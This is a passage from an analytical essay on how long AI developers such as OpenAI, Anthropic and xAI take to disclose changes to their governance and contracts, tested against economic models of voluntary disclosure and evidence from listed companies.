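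Partners would object to disclosure, sometimes with reason. A cloud company that gives one developer generous terms doesn't want its other customers to demand the same. Some partners might prefer an informal understanding to a written clause. That would leave outsiders less informed than before and the developer without an enforceable safeguard. But Larkspur's supplier might never have asked for the power to block safety publications if it had expected customers to read about it.

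The hardest problem is deciding which clauses are tied to a developer's mission. OpenAI might have described the rising profit cap as a financial term, and Anthropic considered its revenue targets immaterial enough to redact. SB 53's requirement to describe and justify each redaction would help with clauses that a developer publishes in part, but not with those it omits. Someone outside the company would need to be able to read the whole contract. New York's office would need many more staff to do this, and developers would pay for them.

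## Why explanations usually follow the change

Developers usually explain a change on the day it takes effect or after someone else has discovered it. The public learned of only two of the 11 changes compared here before they took effect, and it first heard about both from journalists.

### How long the public waited

The table lists the longest disclosure lags first.

| Change | Decided | Took effect | Became public | Who revealed it | Reasons given for the change | Lag |
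| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft gets approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions | By July 2019 | July 2019 | Early 2026, in detail | GeekWire, from court documents | For the investment, not for these rights | More than 6 years |
| Anthropic's trust agreement | Not known | By September 2023 | 26 October 2026 | Anthropic, under SEC rules | For the trust, in 2023 | About 37 months |
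| Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI | Not known | March 2021 | January 2023 | Microsoft | None specific to this deal | About 22 months |
| xAI drops its benefit status | Not known | By 9 May 2024 | 25 August 2025 | CNBC, from filings that a campaign group found | None | At least 473 days |
| Microsoft and OpenAI add a profit test for AGI | Not known | 2023 | December 2024 | The Information, from leaked documents | None | 1 to 2 years |
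| Altman gives up OpenAI's Startup Fund | Not known | By 29 March 2024 | 1 April 2024 | Axios, from an SEC filing | Yes, to journalists | At least 3 days |
| OpenAI agrees terms with the Pentagon | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 28 February 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | 1 day |
| OpenAI restructures | Between May and October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | OpenAI | Yes | About 0 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI separate their payments from AGI | Not known | 27 April 2026, apparently | 27 April 2026 | Both companies | In part | About 0 |
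| Anthropic's founders get 50.1% of the general vote | Between August and October 2026 | About 19 November 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Anthropic, after press reports in August | First through unnamed sources | About −24 days |
| OpenAI's profit cap starts rising by 20% a year | By 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | The Information and The Economist | None | More than a year early |

Several of these dates are uncertain. Nevada records show that xAI had lost its benefit status by 9 May 2024, so 473 days is a minimum. Anthropic may have amended its trust agreement between 2023 and 2026. If so, the public waited less time for the newest terms and may never have seen the oldest. The zeros for OpenAI's restructuring and for the April 2026 contract are correct only if the companies announced the terms on the day they took effect.

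Other entries depend on what counts as the change. The profit cap's lag is negative only because it is counted from the first increase. OpenAI and its investors had signed the term before the press reported it, so counting from the signature would make the lag positive by an unknown amount. For the founders' shares, the count could start from the press report instead of the filing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* relayed The Information's report in August, about three months before the shares existed. The two unnamed sources said the aim was to insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, but the details weren't available and the plan could still change.

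A contract can also become public in pieces. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a cap on revenue-share payments about two weeks before Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft Agree to Cap Revenue-Sharing at $38 Billion* relayed a report of the amount.

The table's biggest problem is that it omits changes nobody has revealed, so it can't support an average and probably makes developers look more open than they are. Recent years look especially good because outsiders have had less time to discover changes. If a developer had rewritten its charter on 1 September 2025 and outsiders took as long to notice as they did with xAI, the change would come to light on 18 December 2026, too late for this comparison.

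Some developers also get more scrutiny than others. Four of the 11 rows concern the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI, which Musk's lawyers and much of the technology press have spent years examining. A smaller developer with the same contract terms might never have appeared in the table.

### What the companies said about timing

Developers often explain a change but rarely explain why the public learned of it when it did. OpenAI came closest with its Startup Fund, when it told Axios that Altman's ownership was temporary and that it had "previously communicated" this, which amounts to denying that there was a delay. When OpenAI refused to release its governing documents, it cited other companies' usual practice, which is a reason never to publish them.

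Anthropic had a legal reason to delay its explanation. Its notice of 1 June 2026 about the planned share offering cited the SEC rule that limits such notices to a few facts. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* quoted almost all of the notice's explanation, that the draft "gives us the option to go public" after the SEC's review. Of the reasons for delay, this is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the rule. The rule explains the delay during the 147 days of confidential review fairly well, but not during the roughly 32 months before that, when Anthropic had announced the trust but had not published the agreement.

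Even when a company explains itself, it may be writing for investors rather than for readers who care about its mission. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic wanted its prospectus to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is roughly what one would expect in a document for people deciding whether to buy shares. But the prospectus was also the first full public account of who can overrule the trust, so readers who cared about the mission had to rely on it too.

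OpenAI sometimes explained a later change without explaining an earlier one. In its account of the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI wrote that the Foundation now holds conventional equity and that all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. This is a reason for ending the profit cap, but it does not explain why OpenAI had earlier agreed to let the cap grow.

xAI gave no reason at all, for the change or for the silence.

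### What outsiders can infer

The remaining motives are inferences. Critics, journalists or readers of the record drew them, and no company has confirmed any of them.

The simplest reason is that the law didn't require companies to say anything. xAI had to file its amendment with Nevada but didn't have to announce it. The lack of a legal duty allows a company to stay silent, but it doesn't by itself explain why a company would want to. OpenAI had no duty to publish its Pentagon terms either, yet it published them within a day.

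The federal government has also been removing reporting duties. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* (2026) reports that two county prosecutors are suing over the Trump administration's decision to exempt US companies from a law on reporting their owners. People who follow AI developers would learn little even if the prosecutors won, because companies send those reports to the Treasury, which doesn't publish them, and the original law already exempted most businesses with more than 20 employees and $5 million in revenue.

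Confidentiality clauses are a more likely explanation when the change is to a contract. Large commercial agreements nearly always contain one, and a developer that publishes a partner's terms without permission can face a claim for damages. This could explain why OpenAI never published the AGI clause on its own. It is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish it together, since the parties can waive confidentiality whenever they both agree. They did so in October 2025, when each posted a list of new terms, and again in February 2026, when they jointly assured the public that the definition of AGI hadn't changed. They could have included the definition in the February post, and neither company appears to have blamed a confidentiality clause for leaving it out.

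A company may also keep quiet to protect its bargaining position. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, needs $2 billion by June and would, if pressed, give a new investor a veto over safety spending. If it publishes a draft containing the veto, every other bidder will ask for one. Microsoft and OpenAI had similar reasons to keep quiet in September 2025, when they announced a preliminary deal in three sentences without disclosing any terms. Each still needed something from the other, and SoftBank's money depended on their finishing the deal by the end of the year.

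Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that bargaining in public can hurt a company, since Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic might have kept its contract if it had been quieter, but the public would then have known much less about which limits the Pentagon wanted to remove, and perhaps nothing until the terms were final.

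### Lawsuits and opponents

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seems a weak explanation for xAI's silence about dropping its benefit status. Lawyers tend to advise silence during a lawsuit, because the other side can quote whatever a company publishes. An announcement would also have been embarrassing, since xAI made the change while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning a charitable mission, an overlap CNBC pointed out. But in November 2024, after the change, xAI and Musk called the company a public benefit corporation in a complaint whose facts they had verified. Anyone carefully hiding the change for the sake of the lawsuit would surely have left that phrase out, since a false statement in a verified complaint is worse than an awkward fact.

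The same litigation shows how early publicity can protect a company. Microsoft, a defendant, argued that Musk had missed a three-year time limit. Musk had sued it in November 2024, so Microsoft needed to show that he knew enough to sue before November 2021. On 22 September 2020, the public learned that OpenAI was giving Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 language model. Two days later, Musk posted, "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Microsoft's lawyer confronted him with that post, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Musk testified that he meant it at the time but that Altman had later reassured him.

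In May 2026 a unanimous jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge saw substantial evidence for the finding and had been prepared to dismiss the case immediately. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Microsoft could use the 2020 posts only because the licence was public, though it isn't clear from the verdict how much weight the jury gave them.

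Microsoft's second investment, by contrast, shows why silence isn't always the safe choice: it can give plaintiffs longer to sue. If Microsoft had announced the investment in March 2021 and the three-year limit had started then, a claim based on it would have expired in March 2024, eight months before Musk sued. Microsoft waited until January 2023, so a plaintiff who learned of the investment that day would have had until January 2026. This example simplifies the law, and Musk's claims didn't rest on that deal alone.

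Fear of opposition has better evidence behind it than any other inferred motive, because opposition worked. OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control about five months after publishing it. During those months, former employees and charities petitioned the two attorneys general to block the plan, Fortune (2025) reported. Executives at other developers could conclude that announcing a change early gives opponents time to stop it. xAI had dropped its own commitment in private a year earlier and faced no petitions.

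Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* complained that OpenAI had announced its plans without publicly explaining how they would serve the nonprofit's charitable purpose. OpenAI did make its case in a private letter to California's attorney general, rather than publishing it where critics could have tested the reasoning. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* counted nearly 20 mentions of Musk in that letter and read them as an attempt to tie all the criticism to a commercial rival. It also pointed to a motive that matters more to investors than to a charity. The restructuring would turn the nonprofit from an active manager into a shareholder that hires and fires directors, an arrangement investors know and like.

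OpenAI may have kept the letter private for an innocent reason, since companies under investigation usually keep such letters private. But as a result, the public could read the plan long before the argument for it.

A final explanation is neglect, which people who study power tend to underrate. Neglect can't explain xAI's amendment, which took a resolution, a vote and a filing, but it explains the following 15 months fairly well, when even xAI's own lawyers kept using the old description. The change could have gone unannounced because announcing it was no one's job, without anyone at xAI deciding to keep it secret.

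### When silence should give a company away

In one economic theory, none of these motives would matter much. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a company can't gain by withholding news because everyone will assume the worst.

Suppose that each company is worth something between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company knows its own value and can prove it at no cost, and investors know that it can. If every company is silent, investors pay the average, 0.5, so every company worth more than that gains by proving its value. The companies still silent are then worth 0.25 on average, so those worth more than 0.25 speak too. That lowers the average to 0.125, and so on. After ten rounds of this process, which economists call unravelling, only companies worth less than about 0.001 are still silent, and investors rightly treat silence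 as the worst possible news.

Real companies keep many secrets. Smith's Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, cover the two standard explanations for this.

Robert Verrecchia's explanation, from 1983, is that disclosure costs something. The cost might be the expense of having the information checked, or the harm done when competitors read it. Let it be 0.1. A company that speaks ends up with its value minus 0.1, while a silent one gets the average value of all the silent companies. There will be some dividing line, *T*, below which companies say nothing. Since values are spread evenly, the silent companies are worth *T* ÷ 2 on average. A company exactly on the line does equally well either way:

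*T* − 0.1 = *T* ÷ 2, so *T* = 0.2

If disclosure costs 0.1, a company worth 0.3 gets 0.2 by disclosing and only 0.1 by staying silent, so it discloses. A company worth 0.15 would get 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 0.1. In this example, companies disclose only if they are worth more than twice the cost of disclosure, so a cost of 0.3 would silence 60% of them and a cost of 0.5 or more would silence them all.

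Smith adds that companies would be better off on average if they could commit never to disclose anything. When disclosure costs 0.1, 80% of companies disclose and pay that cost, which leaves the average company with 0.42 instead of 0.5. OpenAI's policy of releasing no governing documents beyond what the law requires works a bit like such a commitment. If a company never publishes its bylaws, outsiders can't conclude anything from its failure to publish a particular amendment. The public may still lose, because, as Smith notes, disclosure that costs the company something can benefit others.

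Ronald Dye (1985) offered a different explanation, in which disclosure is free but outsiders aren't sure there is anything to disclose. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and investors think each has a 50% chance of having news. About 500 have none and can't prove it, so they stay silent whatever they are worth, and their average value is 0.5. The other 500 know their value, and those below some threshold *T* also stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from the companies with no news.

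The line settles where a company gets the same by speaking as by being silent, so *T* must equal the average value of everyone who is silent:

*T* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *T* × *T* ÷ 2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *T*)

This simplifies to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Counting the companies confirms this. About 207 of the 500 with news are below the line, and they are worth 0.207 on average. Adding the 500 that have no news gives 707 silent companies with an average value of 0.41. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, calls what these 207 companies exploit the "benefit of doubt".

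A company can hide worse-than-average news more easily when investors are less sure it has any news. If investors think there is a 90% chance that a company has news, the line falls to 0.24. If they think the chance is only 10%, the line rises to 0.49, and nearly every company with below-average news can hide it.

### Where the models fit and where they don't

Verrecchia's model, in which disclosure has a cost, suits contract terms. Everyone knew that Microsoft and OpenAI knew how their contract defined AGI, so doubt about whether they had the information, as in Dye's model, can't have protected them. Smith points out that, in general, when managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it is the likelier reason for silence. That cost also helps explain why a company might withhold something favourable. The $38 billion limit on payments to Microsoft was probably good news for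 OpenAI's investors, yet the official announcement left out the figure.

Dye's model fits xAI better. Almost nobody suspected that the company had changed its charter, so its silence revealed nothing. The model also implies that closer scrutiny should make companies more open, since outsiders who expect news are harder to fool. The quick discovery of Anthropic's small charter amendment in September 2026 would fit this, though outsiders found that amendment by reading the charter themselves.

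Even so, changes in control break several of the models' assumptions, most seriously the assumption of a single audience that agrees on what counts as good news. If Larkspur removes its safety committee's veto, investors may value the company more highly while the public has reason to worry. A private developer can tell its investors in a meeting without telling the public. Unravelling then can't start, because the public, which would read silence as bad news, doesn't set the company's price.

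The models also assume that companies don't choose the events they decide whether to disclose, such as the success or failure of a clinical trial. But directors do choose whether to amend a charter, and they may go ahead with an amendment they would otherwise have dropped if they expect no one to notice. Secrecy can therefore affect what companies do as well as what people know about it. None of the calculations above includes this effect.

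In both models, outsiders learn only what the company tells them. But xAI's amendment was on file in a state office the whole time, available to anyone who paid for a copy. It went unnoticed because nobody thought to look, which is a problem of attention more than of disclosure.

Alfred Wagenhofer's less famous 1990 model is closer to OpenAI's case. In it, another party can harm a company, and is more likely to do so the better the company's news is. In one result, as Smith summarises it, companies disclose only middling news. They hide poor news from investors and excellent news from whoever might take away some of the gain. Ending nonprofit control was excellent news for OpenAI's investors, which is why it brought in the attorneys general. Developers who acted on this result would announce minor changes promptly and keep quiet about the most important ones.

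### Evidence from listed companies

Nobody seems to have measured how long private companies take to disclose charter changes, and doing so would probably require reading every state's files. The existing evidence comes from listed companies and mostly concerns earnings.

S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki (2009) found evidence that managers delay bad news, up to a point. They compared how share prices reacted to good and bad announcements about dividends and expected earnings. Prices fell further on bad news than they rose on good news. They concluded that managers released good news early, so investors had already absorbed much of it before the announcement, and withheld bad news until there was too much to hold back.

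Yet managers sometimes release bad news early. Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies warned investors ahead of about 25% of very disappointing quarterly results, compared with under 10% of other results. Skinner argued that they do this because a prompt warning reduces the risk and cost of a lawsuit. Smith cites later work by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma, who estimated that the standard models can't account for how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may also want a reputation for being frank.

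These two findings can be reconciled. Quarterly results come out on a set date, so a manager who hides a bad quarter in May will be found out in July. Jiang draws the same implication from Dye's model, that companies become more willing to disclose bad news as the date of their results approaches. A private developer has no such date for a charter amendment or a voting agreement, and it has few shareholders who might sue over a late warning. The pressures that lead companies to disclose bad earnings early are therefore mostly absent, but the tendency to delay remains.

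Smith lists two studies, by Verrecchia and Joseph Weber (2006) and by Audra Boone and colleagues (2016), which found that companies often redact parts of contracts they must file with the SEC. Another study, by Ian Gow, David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina (2021), found that executives on calls with analysts sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times, which the researchers attributed to commercial secrecy. Revenue targets, payment caps and the length of a licence are that kind of information, but a company's purpose is not, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for silence about a purpose clause.

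Jiang mentions that Dye's model also implies companies are more likely to release bad news after some has already come out from another source. This matches OpenAI's behavior. It explained the Startup Fund to Axios once the filing was public, and it described its new policy on governing documents after WIRED had asked for them. xAI, however, gave no explanation even after a national news report.

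### The case for waiting

Some delay is reasonable because boards consider many changes they never make, and publishing each one would mislead people more than it informed them. For example, someone who read OpenAI's December 2024 plan and then stopped following the news would still believe that the nonprofit had lost control of the business.

Early notice can also prevent a deal that would have been good for the mission. Larkspur's directors, for example, might be discussing a merger with a more cautious competitor, which the public would probably want, and think there is a 30% chance of agreement. If they announced the talks, some engineers would take other jobs, customers would put off signing contracts, and a less scrupulous bidder might make an offer that the shareholders prefer. The chance of agreement might fall to 10%.

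Developers can also disclose a change privately. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of the largest changes, but it doesn't have to announce them to anyone else. This keeps most of the benefit of secrecy while a deal is uncertain.

This case is strong, but it applies only to changes that are still undecided. Once a change has taken effect, disclosing it can no longer sink the deal or mislead people with a draft. The argument therefore can't justify any of the positive lags in the table, except perhaps the shortest, where a company needed a day to write the announcement. Defending xAI's 473-day lag would require a different argument, and commercial secrecy is a weak one when the document is already in a public office.

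The harder cases come between signing and completion. By then the terms are fixed and early notice is much less likely to mislead, but opponents can still stop the change, so a developer might prefer to wait. Listed companies that agree to merge routinely announce it at this stage, and most of their mergers go through. Anthropic published the founders' voting rights 24 days before they took effect, and its offering raised more than it had first planned. A developer that claims it can't give a few weeks' notice of a signed agreement should have to explain what it expects people to do with the information.
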